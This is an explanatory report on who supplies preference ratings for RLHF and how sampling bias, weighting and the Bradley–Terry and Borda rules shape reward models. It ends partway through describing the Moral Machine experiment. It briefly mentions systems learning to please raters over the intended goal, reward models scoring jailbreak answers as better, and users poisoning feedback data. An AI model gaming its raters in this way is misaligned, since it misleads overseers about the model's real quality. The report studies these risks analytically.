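# Who rates AI answers, and why they answer as they do: representativeness and incentives in preference data

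## How ratings become a model of human values

Preference data are records of people choosing between answers written by an AI system. A company or research group shows someone a question and two answers, asks which answer is better, and adds the choice to a dataset of thousands. Developers use these datasets to train and rank chatbots. Researchers call the people who choose annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or voters. In this report they are all called raters, and the raters who contributed to a dataset are its rater pool.

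The best-known training method built on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a tactful reply or a good short story, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. Difficulties start when developers treat these choices as a record of what people in general value. Whether this is justified depends on who the raters were and why they answered as they did.

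### From one choice to a trained system

InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method became the pattern for later systems, is the clearest example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step and gives the numbers.

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text from the internet. A model at this stage does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a later model, Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model added George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. So OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

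Contractors then compared answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The system writes two stories, A and B. A contractor reads both with OpenAI's written instructions at hand and picks A. In practice, contractors ranked four to nine answers at once to save time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The next step uses only the prompt, the winner and the loser of each pair. It leaves out the contractor's reasons and, usually, how much better the winner was.

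A second model, the reward model, now learns to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two stories have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A score therefore doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms.

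Training fits the reward model to one recorded choice at a time. Suppose the untrained model gives story A a score of 0.2 and story B a score of 1.2. The formula then gives the contractor's choice, A, a probability of only 27%. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 1.3. Training reduces the loss by raising A's score and lowering B's, which also shifts the scores of similar answers. After training on the comparisons for 33,000 prompts, the reward model can score stories that nobody has rated, but those scores are extrapolations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference underdetermined outside the range of the data, and adds that the formula doesn't imply that human values really are single numbers.

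In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors. The system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system's answers from changing too much from those it gave before this step, since the scores are only accurate for answers similar to the ones the raters saw.

The method worked by the measure OpenAI chose, which was raters' preference. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, had already warned that testing a system on the workforce that trained it is "perilous". Success on such a test means the system has learned to please those raters, which may not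 be the intended goal. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, they came from the same vendors, so the check doesn't show whether the public would agree.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to train a system on the same human choices without fitting a separate reward model. DPO usually still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, so it shares the limitation described next.

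### One score for everybody

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so the ratings of two people who disagree about the bear story affect the same pair of scores. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that this amounts to assuming one imaginary user whose preferences are the average of everyone's. They add that this average is right only if the raters are representative of the people the system will serve.

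Even with a perfectly representative pool of raters, a single score for each answer can hide whether people disagree or are nearly indifferent. Suppose 100 raters each judge the same pair once, and 60 pick A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41. That gap fits a divided population, in which 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, equally as well as a population of near-indifferent people who would each pick A six times out of ten. Without the raters' identities, nobody can tell from the data which population it was. Tailoring answers to each user would help only in the divided population, where it could satisfy all 100 people, whereas a system using a single score would give everyone A and disappoint 40.

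Barreto and colleagues propose keeping an anonymous rater ID with each choice and fitting scores that can adapt to a person. They call this a small extra requirement, which seems right. For InstructGPT, it would have helped only a little in showing who disagreed about what, because OpenAI saved money by assigning most comparisons to only one contractor each. When contractors labelled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. Standard fitting treats their disagreements as noise around one true score, whether they came from carelessness or from a real difference in values.

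*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on who is in the sample, the formula and the fitting procedure. A different pool of people can produce a different score even if no one changes their mind.

### Who supplies the ratings, and what they get

Paid workers and contractors supply much of the data behind commercial systems. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor that cost around $500,000 and ran for six weeks, with a batch delivered every week and a good part of the early batches thrown away. The workers follow someone else's instructions and judge answers to questions that mostly other people asked. They are often paid per example, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement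 Learning from Human Feedback* that this gives them a reason to cut corners.

Volunteers on public sites get no money. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best known of these sites, a visitor asks two unnamed models a question, reads both answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors get the answers and a tiny influence on a public ranking. They choose whether to take part and what to ask.

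Ordinary users of a product are the third source. Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they like better. Users get nothing right away for answering, except perhaps the hope that the product will improve. Image generators are a partial exception, because someone who picks one of several pictures on Midjourney presumably wants that picture. Companies get this data almost for free, but Casper and colleagues warn that it may be biased, or even poisoned by users who want to corrupt the system.

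AI systems now produce many of the comparisons used in training, and RLHF has become one stage among several. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, though leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. No openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Researchers who study raters therefore rely largely on research datasets, public voting sites and older systems like InstructGPT.

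### What has to be true of the raters

A value model is any model fitted to ratings in order to predict what people prefer or approve. A reward model is the kind that serves in training. To read a value model as a description of what some population values, one has to assume three things:

- The rater pool stands for the target population, meaning the people whose values the developers want the data to represent.
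- The answers express stable preferences, so that the same person would choose the same way next week or under a slightly different wording.
- The raters report those preferences truthfully.

None of these follows from the others. A perfectly drawn national sample could click at random, and forty conscientious contractors remain forty contractors.

There are reasons to doubt each of these even before looking at any data. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that preferences drift over time, possibly even during a long labelling session, while the training method treats every comparison as independent. They also ask whether professional raters who are told what to prioritise follow the instructions or their own values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions,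 time pressure and ambiguity, and mentions that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. That rater can be sincere, but the choice doesn't show what they would want if they knew the answer was wrong.

### What the raters are there for

How much an unrepresentative pool of raters matters depends on the raters' intended role, which developers rarely specify. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

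Under the extension model, raters extend the designers' judgement. The designers have no time to look at tens of thousands of answers, so they hire people to judge as they would. Coyne reasonably puts InstructGPT in this category. The OpenAI researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and selected contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the system to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Coyne calls worries about representation "misplaced" under this model, and expects a well-chosen pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. A contractor who sincerely reports a personal taste that the designers do not share has made a mistake, because the job is to judge as the designers would.

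Alternatively, raters may supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early RLHF work from 2022, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. The right choice of raters then depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, a few pharmacists will judge better than a cross-section of the public. Variety among raters can still help, since some harms are easiest to see for the people exposed to them, but that requires a wide range of raters, not a pool that matches the census. A pool that mirrors the community is the obvious choice when the question is what that community finds offensive. Coyne allows that a handful of people with an unusually good sense of what others think could stand in for it, but someone would still have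 to check that they have this sense, most naturally by asking a representative sample.

Lastly, raters may hold authority, meaning that their choices bind the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not those choices track any independent truth. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". A 2022 method called jury learning comes close to this by having whoever deploys a classifier for toxic comments specify which groups should decide, and in what proportions. Representation matters most here because the raters' authority depends on it. Coyne thinks the raters would need to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the designers would have to consent to being overruled. Neither contractors picked for agreeing with a company nor volunteers who picked themselves are such a selection. Weighting, or counting under-represented groups more heavily, might correct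 an estimate of public opinion from an unrepresentative pool, but it is much less clear that it could give a mandate to people nobody selected.

The job also affects how to word the question, how to check the raters and how to combine their answers. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| Raters' job | A question that fits | Checking the raters | Combining their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
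| Extend the designers' judgement | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with each other | One verdict per case; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters is a good sign | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not screen for agreement | Keep the percentages; the split is the finding |
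| Authority | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Do not screen for agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

Real projects blur whose standard raters should apply. InstructGPT's contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction did not specify whether OpenAI, the rater or the public set the standard. Raters working on the same dataset can then answer different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested.

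Coyne proposes splitting the work. Designers could decide matters of tone themselves, ask a representative pool about offensiveness, send factual questions to people who know the subject, and leave the handling of political controversies to a body with real authority. Somebody still has to combine these judgements in one system and decide how to weigh offensiveness against accuracy. Coyne concedes that this is unresolved, since choosing the weights raises the same question about whose judgement should count.

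The more immediate danger is that a developer will run an extension project but describe the result as what the public wants. Coyne notes that this can make responsibility for a system's harms appear to shift from the developer to the raters. If the developer claims that a value model captures what people value, the ratings also have to serve as evidence of a community's views, so the developer has to defend the make-up of the rater pool.

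## What sampling theory says about an unrepresentative rater pool

The people who rate AI answers are nearly always a convenience sample, meaning people the developer could easily reach who agreed to take part. Survey statisticians have dealt with such samples since at least the 1930s, and most of what they learned applies to preference data with little change.

In a hypothetical target population made up of two equally large groups, people compare two answers to the same question, a chatty one (X) and a formal one (Y). In group A, 70% of people prefer X. In group B, only 20% do. If everyone voted, X would win 45% of the comparisons, the average of the two groups' rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X's score minus Y's would be ln(45/55), or −0.20, so Y would get the higher score.

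Now suppose 1,000 people rate the pair once each, but 800 of them come from group A and 200 from group B. X gets 560 votes from A and 40 from B, or 60% of the total, and the fitted gap becomes +0.41. The ranking has reversed, even though every rater was careful and honest, and training will push the system towards chatty answers that most of the target population doesn't want. Another 100,000 ratings from the same mix of people would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

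### Weighting the pool, and what it costs

The usual repair is weighting. The textbook appendix *Survey Sample Size and Weighting* gives the formula:

w = share of the population / share of the pool

Group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and group B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. X's 560 votes from A now count as 350, and its 40 votes from B count as 100. That makes 450 out of 1,000, which restores the 45% and the gap of −0.20. A developer can do this in training by multiplying the loss from each choice by the rater's weight, as some researchers have done with real models.

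The repair has a price. Each of the 200 raters from group B now counts four times as much as a rater from group A, so the accidents of who those 200 people were matter more too. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the loss, which appears on the site Healthcare Economist in this form:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights here sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 640, so the 1,000 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 640 from a simple random sample. The margin of error grows from about 3.2 percentage points to 4.0. In a pool split 95 to 5, the effective sample size would be 190. If nobody from group B takes part, there are no group B ratings to weight.

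Kish's figure is a rule of thumb because it depends only on the weights, not on the answers. It is right when the two groups agree on a question. On this pair they disagree sharply, and knowing each rater's group removes some of the uncertainty, so a direct calculation gives about 930 instead. Weighting therefore loses the least precision on the questions where it changes the result most.

Survey researchers call the ratio 1,000/640, about 1.56, a design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, list unequal weights as only one of its components. Another is clustering, which matters a lot for preference data. The example involved 1,000 different people, but about 40 contractors supplied the comparisons for InstructGPT. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 ratings from 40 people provide less information about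 a population than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people.

### Where weighting fails

Suppose group B consists of people over 60, and the few who sign up to rate chatbots are the ones who enjoy chatting with a computer. Half of these volunteers pick X, although only 20% of group B as a whole would. The unweighted pool now gives X 66%. Weighting the pool to exactly the right proportions of A and B can only lower this to 60% (half of 70 plus half of 50), so X still gets the higher score, although the true figure is still 45%.

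No one can detect the mistake from the ratings alone, because they look just like ratings from a population in which half of group B really does like X.

Weighting works only if, within each group, taking part is unrelated to the preference. In symbols, P(prefers X | group, takes part) has to equal P(prefers X | group) for every group. Finer groups, such as rural women over 60 without a degree, make this assumption more plausible, but they contain fewer raters, so the weights become more uneven and the effective sample size falls. The developer also needs to know how large each group is in the target population. A census gives those sizes for the adults of one country, but no census covers the users of a worldwide chatbot. Censuses also don't count how many people enjoy talking to a chatbot, which may well be the trait that determines both who volunteers and what they like.

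### Why a larger pool doesn't help

It is tempting to think that a very large number of volunteers must make up for some bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how far this is true. For any sample, however someone collected it, the gap between the sample average and the population average is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for a question that splits people evenly. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer a person would give.

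The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the sample. If we assign each person in the population a 1 for taking part and a 0 for not taking part, the error of the sample average equals the covariance between these numbers and people's answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

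Suppose a million people volunteer out of a population of 100 million, so f is 1%, on a question that splits the population 50/50. Let ρ be 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. On this question, a simple random sample of about 400 people would typically have an error of the same size. The ordinary formula for a random sample would give the million volunteers a margin of error of 0.1 points.

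A small difference in who volunteers can produce such a correlation. If 1.05% of the people who prefer X volunteer, and 0.95% of those who prefer Y, the pool contains 525,000 of the first and 475,000 of the second, and X appears to win by five points. Meng based the figure of 0.005 on a large 2016 election survey, in which the estimated correlation for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump was roughly -0.005. By Meng's rough guess, all the polls before that election together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of that size, they were only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people.

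Population size doesn't matter in a survey with random selection, because chance alone keeps ρ at around 1/√N for a population of N people, or 0.0001 for 100 million. It does matter when volunteers differ even slightly from everyone else, because their ρ doesn't shrink as the population grows. If their ρ is 0.005, it is 50 times what chance would produce in a population of 100 million, and the error is 50 times what a random sample of a million would typically have. Meng concludes that more data of this kind makes us surer of a wrong answer.

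Size helps once the sample covers most of the population. The middle term of the formula is 9.95 when f is 1% and 0.5 when f is 80%. Meng concludes that a self-reported dataset covering 80% of a population may well deserve more trust than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate. No pool of AI raters comes close to covering 80% of the people who use the systems.

Meng shows that the formula also applies to weighted estimates. The weights replace ρ with a new correlation, which is smaller if they are well chosen. They also enlarge the middle term, which for a small sample multiplies the squared error by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the 80/20 example this factor is 1.56, the same as Kish's, so the weights reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than a fifth.

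Nobody can estimate ρ from the ratings alone, because everyone in the data took part. Estimating it also requires the true answer from another source.

### A test against official records

COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was a rare case where survey results could be checked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses, and several online surveys asked adults whether they had had one. In 2021, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

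| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Main weighting traits | Error, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households | Age, sex, state, race, education | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | Age, gender, race, education, income, region, party | 4.2 points |

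Harvard (2021) reports a vaccination rate of 70% from the Facebook survey and 53% from the CDC. Because the true rate was known, Bradley and colleagues could solve Meng's formula for ρ and then calculate how large a random sample would be as accurate as each survey. For estimating the national vaccination rate in April 2021, a week of the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, yet its margin of error was too small to see on their chart. The smallest survey had margins of error wide enough to include the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

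Weak weighting explains part of the Facebook survey's error. The survey didn't adjust for race or education, and its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. But the Census survey did weight on race and education, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also took one Axios–Ipsos wave from March and weighted it only on age and gender. Its estimate got one point worse and ended two points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Recruitment seems to have mattered much more than weighting. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to panel members who have neither, and removing the 21 offline people from that wave moved the estimate by half a point.

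Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small-to-medium online surveys missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with 24 of them above it. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14%.

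Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the US Facebook survey, responded to an earlier draft in *Big data, big problems*. They conceded that their survey overestimated vaccination, but objected that Meng's measure applies only to estimating a population average, while they had built the survey to follow trends and compare places. They calculated that, for ranking the states by vaccination rate, the survey did as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in its worst period, and as well as one of 15,000 or more at other times. They also pointed out that some people misreport their vaccinations, in which case not all of the 17-point overestimate comes from who took part.

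Their reply matters here because a reward model is also used to rank things. A survey that is 15 points too high in every state still gets the order of the states right. An unrepresentative pool can likewise rank answers correctly if its bias favours all of them equally. This is plausible when one answer is correct and the other is gibberish, but much less plausible when one is chatty and the other formal, because the volunteers' taste for chatty answers favours only the chatty one. In the 80/20 example, which is a ranking task, the pool got the order wrong.

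Preference data also have no equivalent of the CDC's count. No agency records how many people would prefer one answer over another, so the closest substitute is to ask a properly drawn sample of people to compare the same pairs of answers.

### What a single score does with a mixed pool

Even with the right people in the right proportions, a developer has to turn their choices into scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when the model's input lacks information that affects the choices. They call this missing information hidden context. Examples include the rater's identity, a passing mood, and the rater's instructions if different raters had different ones.

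"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

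Weighting by family income would help if the customers were richer than applicants in general. But suppose the pool is representative and 70% of applicants have no use for the grant. An answer that leaves it out still wins 70% of the comparisons. If a mention makes each of these applicants 1 point worse off and each of the others 20 points better off, the average benefit is 5.3 points. We can't learn this from the comparisons, because they record which answer each rater preferred but not how strongly.

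Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average benefit from choices alone in every case. Their proof uses only two answers and two imaginary populations. In the first population, half the people gain 3 points from switching to the second answer and half lose 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The second answer is better on average in the first population and worse in the other, yet both populations split 50/50 between the answers. However, if the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted scores do rank the answers by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to strong feelings can be dangerous, because it gives more influence to whoever has the most extreme ones.

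Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count rather than by average benefit. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the other answers in the set. If the model predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score reduces the loss, so at the best fit every answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Higher scores always go with higher predicted win rates, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

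With only two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three, it can go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, in which 60% of people love answer a and the rest get nothing from it:

| Answer | Benefit to raters | Head-to-head results | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | Beats b 60–40, beats c 60–40 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for the rest | Loses to a, beats c 90–10 | 65% |
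| c | 2 for everyone | Loses to both | 25% |

Answer b gets the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer a to b and a brings more than twice as much benefit on average. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these numbers gives b a lead of about 0.15 over a, so the model predicts that 46% of people prefer a to b, when 60% do. More data would not change this, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of how everyone votes.

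Answer b wins because it does so well against c. Without c, which hardly anyone wants, a would beat b, so the mix of answers in a preference dataset matters as well as the mix of raters. Halpern and colleagues worry particularly about near-duplicates. A language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and how many of them end up in the dataset is mostly an accident of sampling. Extra copies of c would help b even if nobody's opinion changed.

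It is debatable whether the Borda count is a bad rule. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be what a company wants for a product with a billion users. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists violating Condorcet consistency among its known defects. Condorcet consistency requires that an option win if it beats every other option head to head, as answer a does. Raters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

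Developers can change the rule without meaning to. Some collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which looks like cleaning up noisy data. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Answer a would then come first, so this step can change which answer the system learns to give. These results all assume unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and has to estimate the rest, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly.

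### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that keeps some of the disagreement among raters. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version of the model outputs a mean and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread is meant to show developers that a hidden factor is dividing the raters, so that they can examine those answers themselves.

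They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the models without labels showing which instruction applied to each comparison. The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25% of the pairs. The ten-score version did worse at first, at 32%. It improved to 13% when they compared the answers by the low end of each one's range of scores, the score it would fall below only 1% of the time. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%.

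That is a good result for a fairly specific problem. The raters had different instructions rather than different values, and the researchers made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. Half of the labels came from GPT-3.5, an AI model, because without them the type of prompt gave away which instruction applied. The researchers tested only the scoring of answers and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

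Judging answers by the low end of their range worked on jailbreaks, but it could do harm elsewhere because it penalises any answer that divides people. With the benefits assumed above for the admissions chatbot, the low end is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so under this rule, too, the chatbot would leave it out. A developer who noticed the wide spread and looked into the reason for it might do better.

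It is also doubtful how much anonymous choices can reveal about the spread in raters' scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who the raters are, no estimator from a broad standard class can reliably recover how much their scores vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows a related problem for models that output a mean and a spread, where many combinations of the two fit the same choices equally well. Its method adds two fixed reference points for each answer, which determine both values if the scores follow a bell curve. The estimates from distributional preference learning depend partly on an assumed shape for the disagreement, and the choices alone aren't enough to fully check that assumption.

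Asking raters different questions could supply some of the missing information. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that two changes to the questions would help tell a divided population from an indifferent one. Asking the same person the same question again shows how much of the disagreement persists, and letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. They have tested their estimators only on synthetic data.

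## Records of who rates: paid workers, volunteers and users

Comparing a rater pool with a target population requires knowing who is in the pool, and outsiders don't know this for most preference datasets. The main exceptions are a few surveys that research teams gave their own workers between 2020 and 2022, and one very large public experiment about driverless cars.

### Two tables of paid workers

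OpenAI sent the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues published the results as percentages, which makes the group look larger than it was. Four respondents were Filipino (22%), four were Bangladeshi (22%) and three were American (17%). Seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe, had one respondent each. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. The contractors who didn't reply may have been quite different.

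OpenAI's previous pool seems to have been different. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper from the company, describes its raters as more likely to be White and American. Two years later, the largest national groups among those who replied came from the Philippines and Bangladesh. A developer that treats both pools as a source of "human preferences" has substantially changed whose preferences it samples, perhaps without meaning to.

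Ouyang and colleagues explain that, for legal reasons, OpenAI could not select contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and used the answers alongside several tests to choose among them. This might produce a team that knows about many groups, but its members would not necessarily belong to them.

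The other detailed record is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes two sets of workers. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. A larger set of general workers, all US-based and from MTurk, mostly did red-teaming, or trying to get the chatbot to say something harmful.

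| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Two companies recruited these pools for similar work at about the same time, and the pools don't resemble each other. Nor do they resemble any obvious target population. Only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers appears as Hispanic, in a country where nearly a fifth of people are. (The ethnicity counts add up to exactly 115, so each worker apparently gave a single answer, and some Hispanic workers may be in the White row.)

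A headcount can also mislead about who supplied most of a dataset's ratings. Among Anthropic's select workers, the half from MTurk usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons. They opted in to more work, and because Anthropic paid them by the task, they had a reason to keep conversations short. The imbalance was greater in a related Anthropic dataset of attacks on chatbots, where about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). If those 50 split their share of the work evenly, and the remaining workers did the same with theirs, Kish's formula puts the effective number of contributors at about 77. A demographic table that counts all 324 workers equally would mostly describe the 274 or so who produced only about 20% of the attacks.

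The same paper compares its workers with the US Census. Of the workers, 79% were White, close to the Census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the Census figure of 32.9%. A developer who checked only race would have concluded that the pool was fairly representative.

Preference data also reflects who wrote the prompts, however representative the raters are. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so Ouyang and colleagues warn that the group leaned towards the company's networks. At least 96% of the prompts and other text were in English.

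### What laboratories disclose now

Google also published tables describing its raters. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on the company's dialogue model, acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not reflect the user base and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. These early tables are small and incomplete.

Bai and colleagues wanted even more openness. In 2022 they complained that companies were making decisions about preference data "in an opaque manner", and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a high-quality dataset instead. They accepted that people could misuse a chatbot to do harm, but saw no similar reason to keep alignment data secret. Privacy was a more serious obstacle, since some companies build their datasets from what users type. The researchers proposed keeping data gathered for alignment separate from commercial data.

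The large laboratories have not done the same. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) write in *Rejected Dialects* of "limited visibility" into who annotates most reward datasets. Outsiders have only some documentation of open datasets, some technical reports, and general surveys of people who do online piecework. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has a short passage on fair pay and safe working conditions for crowd workers, but it does not give the number of workers or any demographic profile.

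Researchers still use old tables of rater demographics because they have nothing newer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reprints the InstructGPT table and notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose many details. The InstructGPT and Anthropic tables are based on a total of 162 survey replies from people who rated the answers of systems the two companies replaced long ago.

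According to the same 2024 paper, the people giving feedback have become significantly more diverse because ChatGPT's users in 193 countries can now provide it. They probably have become more diverse, but a list of countries where users can give feedback doesn't show how many people in each country do.

### The Moral Machine

The record for volunteers is much fuller, although these volunteers judged car accidents, not chatbot answers. The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a cartoon of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and had to choose which of two things it should do. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

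By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million such decisions (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). The site began in English and later added nine other languages.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two testing each of six preferences: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The thirteenth was completely random. The software drew one to five characters for each side from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. It also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the completely random ones.

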